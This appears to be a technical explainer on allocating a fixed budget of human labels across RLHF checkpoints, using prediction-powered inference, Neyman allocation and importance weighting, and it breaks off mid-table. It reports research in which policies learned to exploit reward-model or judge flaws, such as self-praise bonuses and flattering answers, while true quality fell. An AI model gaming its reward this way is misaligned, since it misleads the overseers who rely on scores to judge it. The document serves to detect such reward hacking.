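# Allocating a fixed human-label budget across training checkpoints

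## What do human labels measure during training, and why must the budget be divided?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on human preferences. People compare or rate a model's answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains that training has to use a proxy for what users want because nobody has a universally good reward function for chatbots. Many recent systems replace the reward model with an AI judge that uses written grading criteria. Both approaches score outputs automatically because people are too slow and too expensive to score every output of a training run.

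During training, the team saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint defines a policy, which gives a probability distribution over possible outputs for every prompt. An output's proxy score is its automatic rating, and its human label is the rating a person gives it. The team wants to know each checkpoint's gold quality, the average human label it would get if people labelled all its outputs. Since people will label only some of them, the team has to estimate gold quality from a sample. The labels are also noisy, because two raters can disagree about the same output. If each sampled output gets one label from a randomly chosen rater, the spread of the labels already includes that disagreement, so the formulas need no extra term for it.

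The residual is an output's human label minus its proxy score. The average residual over a checkpoint's outputs measures how much the proxy misjudges that checkpoint, and it can be large. In *CogEvol* (2026), a paper on training models to generate interactive learning pages, independent raters scored 128 pages without seeing the automatic reward. On scales from 0 to 1, the reward averaged 0.54 and the human ratings averaged 0.25, so the mean residual was −0.29.

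A constant error of that size would do little harm, because the team could spend its whole budget measuring the error at the first checkpoint and then correct every later average by the same amount. It has to divide the budget across checkpoints because training changes the error.

### How training pulls the score away from human judgement

A proxy score is human judgement plus an error, so a training method that searches for high scores will find outputs with large positive errors as well as good outputs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out the simplest case, in which the error is independent of quality and both follow normal distributions. Each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average, Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)) points of real quality, or half a point if the two variances are equal. Under these assumptions,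 quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Human labels were too expensive for tracing whole curves in their experiments, so they used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard in place of human judgement. They trained smaller proxy models on labels from the gold model and optimised language models against those proxies. The gold score rose and then declined while the proxy score kept climbing. Independent, normally distributed error cannot produce that decline, so either the errors had a different distribution or the proxy failed in some other way. In either case, a residual measured early in the run may not hold later, and the proxy will probably overrate later checkpoints more than earlier ones.

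The rise and fall followed regular curves. KL divergence from the starting policy, in nats, measured how far a policy had moved. It is zero when the two policies give identical output distributions, and d is its square root. In best-of-n sampling, where the model drafts n outputs and the proxy picks one, the gain in gold score followed d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. In reinforcement learning, the gain followed d(α − β log d). The constants depended on the proxy model's size and training data, but the effect of the data was unclear until recently. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the measurements with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL divergence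 and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Because of the logarithm, ten times as much preference data supports only about 2.3 nats of further movement.

A team whose standard is human judgement cannot use these curves to find its own turning point, because fitting the constants requires a gold model that can score everything. Experience with similar runs does not help much either. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model against an AI judge with a deliberately added flaw, such as a bonus for certain words or for self-praise, and tracked the score without the bonus. The model learned to exploit the flaw in six of eight combinations of flaw and dataset, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It scored 42.8 on the HealthBench benchmark before any of this training.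 After training on medical questions, it scored 47.4 when trained without the self-praise bonus and 36.1 when trained with it.

The clean score in that experiment still came from an AI judge, so the gap shows that a known error grew but doesn't measure disagreement with people. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used a firmer measure, correct answers to reasoning problems, and found the same pattern. Accuracy fell sharply late in training while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator true answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

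Scoring more outputs with the proxy would not have exposed any of these failures. Lambert uses this point to distinguish over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does badly on new examples of the task it trained on, so testing it on held-out prompts will reveal the problem. An over-optimised model scores better on the proxy, even on new prompts, but the proxy itself is faulty. To detect that, someone has to assess the outputs by a different measure.

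### Combining a few labels with many scores

The proxy is still worth having, because it is cheap and usually correlates with what people think. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general method for using such predictions without having to trust them. For an average it rests on a simple identity. Every human label equals the proxy score plus the residual, so

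average human label = average proxy score + average residual.

The average proxy score needs no people, and the team can estimate it from a large number N of outputs. The average residual does need people, and the team estimates it from a much smaller number n of labelled outputs. The prediction-powered estimate is the sum:

estimated gold quality = (mean proxy score over N outputs) + (mean residual over n labelled outputs).

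Each mean is an unbiased estimate of its own average, so the sum is an unbiased estimate of gold quality however bad the proxy is. A proxy that overrates everything by 0.29 adds 0.29 to the mean score and takes 0.29 off the mean residual. If the two samples are independent, their variances add:

variance = Var(proxy)/N + Var(residual)/n.

The square root of this variance is the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. With human labels alone, the variance would be Var(human label)/n. When N is in the thousands and n is around a hundred, the proxy term is close to zero, so the proxy lowers the variance if residuals vary less than labels do. Labelling some of the N outputs, instead of drawing a separate sample, changes the variance only by a term of order 1/N. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the difference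 estimator.

The guarantee requires that the proxy has not learned from the labels used to check it, since a reward model retrained on those labels would show residuals that are too small. The labelled outputs must also be a random sample of the outputs whose average the team wants, or a sample with known labelling probabilities. In the second case, the team weights each residual by the inverse of its labelling probability. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (Sfyraki and Wang, 2026) analyses an estimator that uses this weighting.

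A series of checkpoints complicates sampling because labels on the third checkpoint's outputs are a random sample of what that checkpoint writes, and the fourth writes something else. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, describe the same problem in customer surveys, where the correction can be biased if the labelled and AI-scored cases come from different populations and the analyst doesn't reweight. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, derive estimators for the case where the mix of inputs differs but the relation between input and label stays the same. This case describes two checkpoints reasonably well, as long as a rater's opinion of a given answer does not depend on which checkpoint wrote it and rating standards hold steady over the run.

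### A run with 1,000 labels

Suppose a team has a budget of 1,000 human labels for a training run with 10 checkpoints. It draws 10,000 outputs from each checkpoint and gives each one a proxy score. A human labels an output 1 if it is good enough and 0 if it isn't, so gold quality is the share of outputs that people would accept. That share is near one half here, so the labels have a standard deviation of 0.5, while the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.4.

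Splitting 1,000 labels evenly across ten checkpoints gives 100 labels each. Human labels alone then give a standard error of 0.5/√100 = 0.05, and the prediction-powered estimate gives about 0.4/√100 = 0.04. This narrows the 95% interval from about ±0.10 to ±0.08, which would take about 156 labels per checkpoint without the proxy. If the proxy scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the proxy term raises the variance only from 0.0016 to 0.001609, so adding more proxy scores would barely improve the estimate. Using all 1,000 labels on a single checkpoint would reduce its standard error to 0.013, about a third of the even split's, but would leave the other nine with no human labels.

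Residuals do not always vary less than labels. Subtracting a noisy score from a label can add more variation than it removes, and it does so whenever the covariance between label and score is less than half the variance of the score. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, repaired this with a tuning weight λ on the proxy:

estimate = mean human label over n + λ × (mean proxy score over N − mean proxy score over the n labelled outputs).

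Setting λ to 1 gives back the plain prediction-powered estimate, and setting it to 0 leaves human labels alone. The bracket averages zero, so any fixed λ keeps the estimate unbiased and the choice affects only its variance. Minimising the variance gives

best λ = Cov(label, proxy) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(proxy)],

variance at the best λ = (Var(label)/n) × [1 − ρ² × N/(n + N)],

where ρ is the correlation between human label and proxy score. When N is much larger than n, the bracket is close to 1 − ρ². Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn this into a rule of thumb for planning: the proxy cuts the number of labels needed by a fraction ρ². The running example fits a correlation of 0.6. Its square is 0.36, so 64 labels with the proxy do the work of 100 without it.

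The weight matters most when the proxy is poor or on the wrong scale. Here are three proxies from the example, each with 100 labels at a checkpoint. Human labels alone would give 0.050.

| Proxy | Correlation with labels | Standard error at λ = 1 | Best λ | Standard error at best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded score, standard deviation 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.040 | 0.99 | 0.040 |
| Yes/no AI judge that matches people on 80% of good and 80% of bad outputs | 0.6 | 0.045 | 0.59 | 0.040 |
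| Weak graded score, standard deviation 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.053 | 0.33 | 0.049 |

The weak score makes the estimate worse at full weight but slightly improves it at a third of that weight. Angelopoulos and colleagues saw the same behaviour in simulations with 10,000 unlabelled cases, where the tuned estimate was essentially never worse than either plain alternative. Real proxies span this whole range. Across the 68 survey tasks that Ye and colleagues studied, the best weight ran from 0 to 0.72, and the AI's answers did not reduce variance at all on 38% of the questions.

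The team has to estimate λ from the same 100 labels. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) note in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that treating the estimated weight as fixed can make intervals too narrow. In their simulations, the usual significance test could also reject too often when labels were few. The 0.04 is therefore slightly optimistic. It also assumes that the residuals' standard deviation stays at 0.4 through all ten checkpoints, but a policy that has learned to exploit the proxy may well weaken the correlation on which that number depends.

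### What the labels are for

The best way to divide 1,000 labels depends on how the team will use the results. If the team wants to know the level of gold quality at each checkpoint, for instance to report how good each version is, a standard error of 0.04 is tolerable. With that error, the team can distinguish an acceptance rate of 50% from one of 65%, but not from one of 55%.

A team may care more about the change between two checkpoints, which shows whether the latest stretch of training helped. This change is harder to measure because the variances of two independent samples add. If each checkpoint's standard error is 0.04, the standard error of the difference is 0.04 × √2, or about 0.057. By the formulas of Chen and colleagues, an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change at the 5% significance level takes about 250 labels per checkpoint, but the even split supplies only 100. Using the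 same prompts for both checkpoints helps because differences in prompt difficulty then cancel. In six machine-translation datasets, Gao and colleagues found that using different inputs for the two systems raised the variance of the prediction-powered comparison by between 11% and 167% on average. When they used one AI judge's scores without human labels, the nominal 95% intervals were very narrow and contained the true difference only about 30% of the time.

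The team may instead mainly want early warning of a fall in quality, so that it can stop the run or return to an older checkpoint. Precise estimates at healthy checkpoints help little with this. Labels would help most just after the fall starts, but nobody knows beforehand when that will be. Checking more often shortens the delay in detecting a fall, but it leaves fewer labels for each check and adds chances of a false alarm.

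The team can schedule its labels in three ways. It can buy fresh labels at every checkpoint, 100 at each in the example, and judge each checkpoint only by its own labels. It can pool older labels with a smaller number of new ones, giving each older label an importance weight based on how much more or less likely the new policy is to produce the labeled output than the old one was. Or it can label an early checkpoint thoroughly, carry the mean residual forward, and relabel only when a trigger, a condition set before the run, is met.

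## How far do fresh labels at every checkpoint go, and how should they be split?

Buying fresh labels at every checkpoint is the simplest of the three schedules and the easiest to trust. Each checkpoint is judged only on its own outputs, so its prediction-powered estimate is unbiased however much training has changed the model, and the team doesn't need to know the size of that change. An unlucky sample at one checkpoint also doesn't affect the estimate at the next.

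The drawback is that each checkpoint gets only part of the budget. If residuals have a standard deviation of σ and the team splits B labels evenly across K checkpoints, each estimate has a standard error of σ × √(K/B). With 1,000 labels and σ = 0.4, the standard error is 0.028 for five checkpoints, 0.040 for ten, 0.057 for twenty and 0.089 for fifty. At fifty checkpoints, the 95% interval is about ±0.18, and 20 labels per checkpoint are too few to estimate the tuning weight λ well. A team that saves fifty checkpoints may therefore do better to collect labels at only every fifth one.

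### The square-root rule

An even split is best only when all checkpoints are equally hard to measure, equally important and equally expensive to label. Suppose checkpoint k gets n_k labels at a cost of c_k each, its residuals have standard deviation σ_k, and the team gives it a priority w_k. The team wants to minimise the total weighted variance without exceeding its budget:

minimise Σ w_k σ_k² / n_k, subject to Σ c_k n_k = B.

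One more label at checkpoint k lowers its term by about w_k σ_k² / n_k². Dividing by the cost gives the reduction per unit of budget, w_k σ_k² / (c_k n_k²). If this is higher at one checkpoint than at another, moving some budget to it lowers the total, so at the best split it must be the same everywhere. Solving for n_k gives

n_k proportional to √(w_k σ_k² / c_k).

This is Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934 for surveys of a population divided into groups. Because of the square root, a checkpoint with four times the priority gets only twice the labels, and one whose outputs cost four times as much to label gets half as many.

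Suppose that in the running example the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2 at the first five checkpoints and 0.5 at the last five, with equal priorities and costs. The ten standard deviations add up to 3.5, so each early checkpoint gets 1,000 × 0.2/3.5, or about 57 labels, and each late one gets about 143. The variances of the ten estimates add up to 0.01225, about 16% less than the 0.0145 from an even split. The standard error rises from 0.020 to 0.026 at the early checkpoints and falls from 0.050 to 0.042 at the late ones.

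A 16% saving is modest when the residuals' standard deviation rises from 0.2 to 0.5, which is a drastic change. For pass/fail labels with a standard deviation of 0.5, a residual standard deviation of 0.2 requires a correlation of at least 0.92 between label and proxy score. At 0.5, the residuals vary as much as the labels themselves, so subtracting the proxy score no longer helps. With equal priorities and costs, the even split's total variance exceeds the minimum by a fraction equal to the squared coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of the σ_k. In the example, that is 0.43², or 18%. If the residuals' standard deviation rose only from 0.35 to 0.45, the excess would be less than 2%, and the team could split its labels evenly without losing much.

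Priorities can matter more. If the team mainly wants to compare each later checkpoint with the first, the first checkpoint's variance enters all nine comparisons and each other variance enters only one, so the first has a priority of 9 and the rest have 1. If residuals vary equally everywhere, the first checkpoint should get three times as many labels as any other, or 250 against about 83. With σ = 0.4, the standard error of each comparison falls from 0.057 under an equal split to 0.051.

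### Learning the residual spread while spending

The square-root rule requires the spreads σ_k, which nobody knows before buying labels. A team could run a pilot, but small pilots give unreliable estimates and large ones use up the budget. Ye and colleagues designed an algorithm for customer surveys that learns the spreads from the same labels it uses for the estimates. Its units are survey questions, and an AI model predicts each person's answer.

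The algorithm begins by buying a few human answers to every question, three each in the experiments. For each question it fits λ, restricted to between 0 and 1, and computes the variance of what remains after subtracting λ times the prediction from the human answer. It then calculates

index = priority × (estimated residual variance + bonus) / (cost × n²),

where n is the number of human answers the question already has. The next label goes to the question with the highest index, and the algorithm updates its estimates and repeats. Apart from the bonus, the index is the reduction in variance per unit of budget from the derivation above. For two questions with residual variances of 4 and 1 and ten labels each, another label is worth 0.04 on the first and 0.01 on the second. The first question therefore gets new labels until it has twice as many as the second.

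The bonus guards against misleading early labels. The first three residuals on a hard question may happen to lie close together. Without a bonus, that question would look easy and get few further labels, so the wrong estimate would persist. The bonus is large when a question has few labels and shrinks as it gets more, which is why such algorithms are called upper-confidence-bound methods.

Ye and colleagues proved that, with a suitable bonus, the expected excess variance over the best possible split shrinks in proportion to ln B / B². Total variance shrinks as 1/B, so the relative excess shrinks roughly as ln B / B. The theorem assumes bounded answers and predictions, and nonzero residual variance on every question. It doesn't cover the scaled-down bonus they used in their experiments, and it doesn't guarantee that ordinary confidence intervals remain valid when the algorithm uses earlier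 answers to allocate later labels.

Their test used 68 multiple-choice questions, each answered by between 651 and 2,058 people. GPT-4.1-mini predicted each person's answers from their profile. Because the full answers were available, the researchers could calculate the best split and compare each method with it over 500 resampled surveys. With 500 labels, the algorithm's variance was 5.2% above the minimum. This excess fell to 3.8% with 1,000 labels, 2.1% with 2,000 and 1.2% with 4,000, while an even split stayed near 10% throughout. For a method that spent half of its remaining budget on a pilot and then fixed the shares, the excess fell from 6.4% to 1.9% over the same range.

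These percentages overstate the practical gain because they assume the best λ is known, while the final estimates also contain error from fitting λ to a few labels. With 2,000 labels, the algorithm's actual squared error was 2.7% lower than the even split's, and at best it matched the even split with 4.5% fewer labels. The even split did fairly well even though the residual variances ranged tenfold, from 0.024 to 0.239. In simulations with 100 questions and more uneven difficulty, the even split was 36.4% above the minimum with 2,000 labels, compared with 3.4% for the algorithm, and the algorithm matched the even split with up to 22.7% fewer labels. In constructed versions of the survey where priorities, costs and difficulty varied together, the error was up to 40% lower than with an even split.

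A run with ten checkpoints probably resembles the survey more than the simulation, unless the team cares much more about some checkpoints than others. If the residual spreads are all equal, learning them can only waste labels. An earlier version of the paper tested that case by rescaling the survey questions to equal difficulty, and the algorithm ended 1.9% above the even split.

### Checkpoints arrive in order

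The survey algorithm can return to any question at any time. A team can also store the outputs of checkpoint 3 and label more of them after checkpoint 8, but by then it has already decided whether to continue from checkpoint 3. To use labels for decisions during the run, the team must choose each n_k before it knows how variable later residuals will be.

The square-root rule then needs a forecast. With equal priorities and costs, and R labels left, the team should spend

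n_k = R × σ_k / (σ_k + sum of the forecast σ for all later checkpoints).

The result depends heavily on the forecast. Suppose the team correctly expects residuals of 0.2 at the first five checkpoints, and then expects them either to stay there or to jump to 0.5.

| Forecast for the last five | Actual outcome | Labels per checkpoint, early and late | Total variance | Compared with an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
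| Stays at 0.2 | Jumps to 0.5 | 100 and 100 | 0.0145 | Same |
| Jumps to 0.5 | Jumps to 0.5 | 57 and 143 | 0.0123 | 16% lower |
| Jumps to 0.5 | Stays at 0.2 | 57 and 143 | 0.0049 | 23% higher |

In the first row, the team notices the jump only after using half its budget. It has 500 labels left for five equally difficult checkpoints, so learning the new spread doesn't help. In the last row, the team saved labels that it turned out not to need. The percentage loss there is larger than the gain in the second row, but the absolute loss is smaller, 0.0009 against 0.0023. If the goal is to minimize total variance, holding labels back is the better choice when the chance of such a jump is above about 29%.

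Neyman allocation depends on the spread of the residuals, which rises when the policy exploits the proxy on some prompts and not on others. If the proxy overrates every output by the same additional amount, the spread stays the same, so over-optimisation can grow without a jump in spread. The spread can also fall late in a failing run. If people accept only 10% of outputs, the labels have a standard deviation of 0.3, down from 0.5 when they accept half.

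Earlier training runs might supply the forecast. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) uses past surveys to predict each new question's residual variance before anyone collects new answers. Wrong predictions make the split less efficient but leave the inference valid. The paper also recommends a minimum number of labels for each question, enough to estimate λ and form an interval. Forecasts for training runs may be poor, since exploitation began at very different steps in Wang and colleagues' broadly similar runs.

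The team should also set n_k before it sees any labels from checkpoint k. If it labels a first batch and buys more only when the residuals vary a lot, it can bias the estimate. Suppose the labels are pass/fail and the true acceptance rate is below one half. A batch with unusually few passes will also vary unusually little, so the team would stop early and keep the low estimate. After a batch with more passes, it would buy more labels, which would tend to bring the estimate closer to the true rate. The team can avoid this bias by choosing n_k from the spread of residuals at earlier checkpoints.

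### Using the same prompts at successive checkpoints

A team interested in change can gain more from its choice of prompts than from moving labels between checkpoints. Suppose it draws one random set of 100 prompts, has both checkpoints answer them and sends all 200 answers to humans. If a prompt is one on which the proxy tends to be too generous, the proxy will probably overrate both answers, and much of that error cancels in the difference. With equal residual spread and a correlation of r between the two residuals on the same prompt,

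variance of the change = 2σ²(1 − r) / n.

With σ = 0.4, n = 100 and r = 0.5, using the same prompts at both checkpoints lowers the standard error of the change from 0.057 to 0.040. Separate prompts would need 200 labels per checkpoint to reach the same precision. The table also gives the chance of detecting a 10-point change at the 5% level.

| Correlation of residuals | Standard error of a change | Chance of detecting a 10-point change | Standard error of the ten-checkpoint average |
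|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.057 | 42% | 0.013 |
| 0.25 | 0.049 | 53% | 0.023 |
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 71% | 0.030 |
| 0.75 | 0.028 | 94% | 0.035 |

The last column assumes that all ten checkpoints share the same prompts. An unlucky set of prompts then pushes every estimate in the same direction, so averaging across checkpoints no longer removes much of the error. Sharing prompts doesn't change the precision of the estimate at any single checkpoint.

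The correlation r has to be estimated from data. If each checkpoint draws its answer independently and different people rate the answers, r equals the share of residual variance that comes from the prompt. The rest comes from differences between answers and between raters. Residuals exclude any prompt difficulty that the proxy score captures, so they may be less correlated than raw human labels. In the formula above, the 11% and 167% increases in variance that Gao and colleagues found in translation datasets correspond to correlations of about 0.10 and 0.63.

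Survey statisticians have studied the same choice since the 1940s as sampling on successive occasions. In *Sampling on Successive Occasions with Partial Replacement of Units*, Patterson (1950) developed the theory for surveys that keep some respondents between rounds and replace the others. Keeping everyone is best for measuring change, but replacing some respondents is better for measuring the current level. Statisticians can then use the kept respondents' earlier answers to predict their new ones, and correct for how unusual those respondents were in the earlier round.

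For two rounds of equal size, the best share of prompts to keep is √(1 − r²) / (1 + √(1 − r²)), which is 46% at r = 0.5. This reduces the variance of the current level by about 7% at r = 0.5 and by 20% at r = 0.8. For checkpoints, the method doesn't require the two policies to write similar answers, because both answer prompts from the same source and people label the new answers too. Keeping half the prompts and replacing the rest is a reasonable compromise. If r = 0.5 and the estimates don't use old labels, the standard error of a change would be 0.049.

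### How many outputs to score for each label

So far we have assumed that proxy scores are free. That is nearly true for a small reward model, but less so for an AI judge that reasons at length about every answer. Generating the outputs to be scored also adds to the cost. If one budget pays for generation, scoring and human labels, the team has to decide how many outputs to score for each human label.

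Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derived the best fixed rate. The team scores T outputs and sends each one to a human with the same labelling probability p. It then averages the proxy scores and adds, for each labelled output, the residual divided by p. Let V be the variance of human labels and M the mean squared residual. The variance of the estimate and its expected cost are

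variance = (V − M + M/p) / T,

cost = T × (p × cost of a label + cost of a score).

Raising p makes each output more informative but leaves money for fewer outputs. Multiplying the two expressions removes T, and minimising the product over p gives their Proposition 1:

p = √[(cost of a score / cost of a label) × M / (V − M)].

This applies when M is less than V × cost of a label / (cost of a label + cost of a score). Otherwise the proxy isn't worth its cost, and the team should label every output.

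In the running example V is 0.25, and M is 0.16 if the residuals average zero. If a human label costs $1 and generating and scoring an output costs 1 cent, the best p is √(0.01 × 0.16/0.09) = 0.13, or one human label for every 7.5 scored outputs. The example instead scores 10,000 outputs for every 100 labels, which costs $200 per checkpoint and gives a standard error of 0.040. At the best ratio, the same $200 buys about 186 labels and 1,395 scored outputs, and the standard error falls to 0.030. If a scored output costs a hundredth of a cent, the best ratio is 75 outputs per label, so scoring 10,000 outputs for 100 labels is about right.

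M includes the average error as well as the spread around it. A proxy that overrates every output by an extra 0.29, the average gap in *CogEvol*, would raise M from 0.16 to 0.244 and the best labelling rate from 13% to 64%. A constant error no longer cancels exactly because the number of labelled outputs varies by chance under this design. The team can avoid most of this increase by adding the previous checkpoint's mean residual, which is negative when the proxy overrates, to every proxy score before it starts. The estimate remains unbiased because the proxy can depend on past labels under this method.

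The formula also needs V and M in advance, but both depend on labels the team has not yet bought, so Angelopoulos and colleagues describe their solutions as targets to approximate. The previous checkpoint is the obvious source of estimates. Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive a rule that varies the labelling probability from output to output, which helps if the proxy is much less reliable on some outputs than on others.

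### Should some labels go into improving the proxy?

Human labels can also retrain the proxy. A better proxy leaves less residual variance, but any label that has trained it can no longer measure its error fairly. Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, worked out how to divide n labels between the two uses. If s labels go into retraining, the remaining n − s correct the retrained proxy, and with many proxy scores the variance is

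residual variance after retraining on s labels / (n − s).

They assume that the residual variance falls along a power law, a × s^(−α) + b, where b is the part that no amount of retraining removes. The best s then solves

α a n s^(−α−1) − (α + 1) a s^(−α) − b = 0.

If b is zero, the best share for retraining is α/(α + 1) whatever the budget. If b is positive, the best share is smaller and shrinks as the budget grows.

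The rule was tested on wine reviews, using a small network trained on text embeddings to predict experts' ratings on a scale from 80 to 100. The fitted values were a = 11.06, α = 0.318 and b = 2.17. For 10,000 labels, the rule assigned 10.3% to retraining. The narrowest intervals came at 10%, with little difference between 5% and 20%. With the same constants, the best share for 1,000 labels would be about 14%. The combined method needed 48% to 54% fewer labels than a plain average of human ratings.

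The researchers also trained the network to minimise the variance of the residuals instead of the standard squared error, which lowered the final variance by 22% to 42%. Squared error also penalises constant error, which the correction step removes anyway.

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues found a similar balance in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), where they divided 1,000 human survey responses between fine-tuning a model and correcting it. Of the five splits they tried, the one with 20% for fine-tuning had the lowest bias. Using 40% to 80% for fine-tuning gave larger efficiency gains but also more bias and uncertainty.

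Both experiments trained a predictor for the task almost from scratch, whereas a team in the middle of a training run already has a proxy, perhaps trained on many thousands of labels. For that team, using s of n labels for retraining helps only if it cuts the residual variance by more than the fraction s/n. For 100 of 1,000 labels, the residuals' standard deviation would have to fall from 0.40 to below 0.38. Under the wine-review power law, retraining a proxy already trained on S comparable labels would help only if the new budget were more than about three times S. A budget of 1,000 labels would almost never be that large. The best argument for retraining is that the new labels are not comparable to the old ones. They cover outputs that the policy has recently learned to produce, where the proxy may have errors that its original training data never exposed. Neither study tested this.

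The team may not have to reserve some labels for training the proxy and others for measuring its error. With cross-fitting, it splits the labels into groups, trains a separate proxy for each group on all the other groups, and measures each proxy's residuals only on the group left out of its training. The order of checkpoints also makes it easier to use labels for both purposes. Labels from checkpoint 4 can first correct the existing proxy's scores at checkpoint 4 and then help retrain the proxy for checkpoint 5, where new labels will measure its error. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) uses a similar sequence within one dataset, fine-tuning its predictor after each batch of, for example, 100 labels and then updating the rule that selects outputs for labelling.

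Retraining the proxy can conflict with reusing prompts across checkpoints. A proxy trained on human labels for 100 prompts at checkpoint 4 may predict unusually well on the same prompts at checkpoint 5. Its residuals on those prompts would then be smaller than on other prompts, which would bias the corrected estimate. The team can avoid this by replacing part of the prompt set at each checkpoint and retraining only on labels from prompts permanently retired from measurement.

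## How can old labels be reweighted, and when does that stop working?

By the tenth checkpoint of the example run, the team has already paid for 900 human labels on outputs from earlier checkpoints. Those labels are now stale, and if the team relies only on fresh ones, it judges the tenth checkpoint on 100 labels. Importance weighting is a way to use the stale labels as well.

The old labels are needed only to estimate the mean residual, because the team can compute the mean proxy score from 10,000 outputs of the new checkpoint without human labels.

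### Reweighting the residuals

Let q be the probability that the old policy gives a certain answer to a prompt, and p the probability that the new policy gives it. The importance weight of that answer is w = p/q. If both checkpoints draw prompts from the same source, the probability of the prompt itself cancels. Then

average residual under the new policy = Σ p × residual = Σ q × (p/q) × residual = average of w × residual under the old policy.

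The labelled old outputs are a random sample from the old policy, so their mean estimates the last average:

estimated gold quality = (mean proxy score over N new outputs) + (1/n) Σ w_i × residual_i.

For example, suppose 20% of the old policy's answers flatter the user and 40% of the new policy's do. On average, the proxy overrates flattering answers by 0.3 and scores the rest correctly. A flattering answer gets a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2, and any other answer gets 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Among 100 old labels, about 20 are on flattering answers, so the weighted mean residual is 20 × 2 × (−0.3)/100 = −0.12. This is correct for the new policy, while the unweighted mean would be −0.06.

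Angelopoulos and colleagues covered this case, known as covariate shift, in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. They showed that when the weights are known, a valid interval for the weighted residual gives a valid interval for the whole estimate.

In a finite sample the weights rarely average exactly 1. If every residual were −0.29 and the sampled weights happened to average 0.9, the formula above would give −0.26. Self-normalisation fixes this by dividing by the total weight:

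weighted mean residual = Σ w_i × residual_i / Σ w_i.

This gives −0.29 whatever the weights are, and it also works when the team knows the weights only up to a constant factor. The estimate is slightly biased, but the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the standard error.

One of the method's three assumptions is that the old policy could have produced every output that the new one produces, at least wherever the proxy is wrong. Agarwal, Basu and colleagues call this condition support in *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017). A language model gives every possible next token some probability, so the condition formally holds if the team samples from the full distribution. It fails under common settings such as top-p sampling, which discards unlikely tokens before each draw. An answer containing a discarded token then has zero probability,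 and reweighting the other answers cannot make up for its absence. Zou and colleagues make a stronger assumption, called overlap, which also keeps the weights below a fixed limit.

Reweighting also requires rating standards to stay the same, because weights based on output probabilities can't correct for a change in the rating instructions. Having current raters re-rate a few old outputs is a simple check.

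Finally, the team needs the probability of each old output under both policies. It can store the old probabilities when it generates the outputs, and get the new ones by running the stored text through the new checkpoint. This run must use the same sampling settings that produced the outputs, and should use the same software. *VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training language models on outputs of older policies, points out that training and inference software can give different results for the same input, especially in models that route each token to different sub-networks.

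If the probabilities are missing, the team can estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell old outputs from new ones. If it trains on equal numbers of each, the odds it assigns to an output being new are an estimate of that output's importance weight. The classifier needs no human labels, so it can learn from all the stored outputs. But its errors carry over into the weights, and it will be least reliable on kinds of output that only one of the policies produces often.

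### How many labels survive the reweighting?

Unequal weights make the estimate less precise because a few heavily weighted outputs determine most of it. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

ESS is n when all n weights are equal and close to 1 when one weight is far larger than the rest combined. In the flattery example, the 100 weights add up to 100 and their squares to 125, so ESS is 100²/125 = 80. With a residual standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is about 0.4/√80 = 0.045, compared with 0.040 for 100 fresh labels.

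As the number of labels n grows, ESS/n approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the average squared weight over the old policy's outputs. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) reviews why ρ matters. For any quantity between −1 and 1, the self-normalised estimate has a bias and a mean squared error of at most 4ρ/n each. If n is much smaller than ρ, the estimate can be badly wrong with high probability for some such quantity.

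The fraction ESS/n has an exact formula in two simple cases. The first is best-of-n sampling, with the old policy writing the drafts. (Here n is the number of drafts, not the number of labels.) Suppose scores are continuous, so that there are no ties. An answer that outscores a share u of the old policy's answers wins if the other n − 1 drafts all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1). Its weight is therefore n × u^(n−1). Averaging the square over u from 0 to 1 gives ρ = n²/(2n − 1), so

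ESS fraction = (2n − 1)/n², KL divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The other case is a simplified picture of gradual training. Suppose outputs differ in one feature that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and training shifts its mean by d. The general formula for normal distributions given by Sanz-Alonso and Wang then reduces to ρ = exp(d²), so

ESS fraction = exp(−d²), KL divergence = d²/2.

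The table applies both formulas to 100 old labels whose residuals have a standard deviation of 0.4.

| Change in the policy | KL divergence (nats) | exp(KL) | ESS of 100 old labels | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 0.64 | 1.9 | 44 | 0.060 |
| Best of 16 | 1.84 | 6.3 | 12 | 0.115 |
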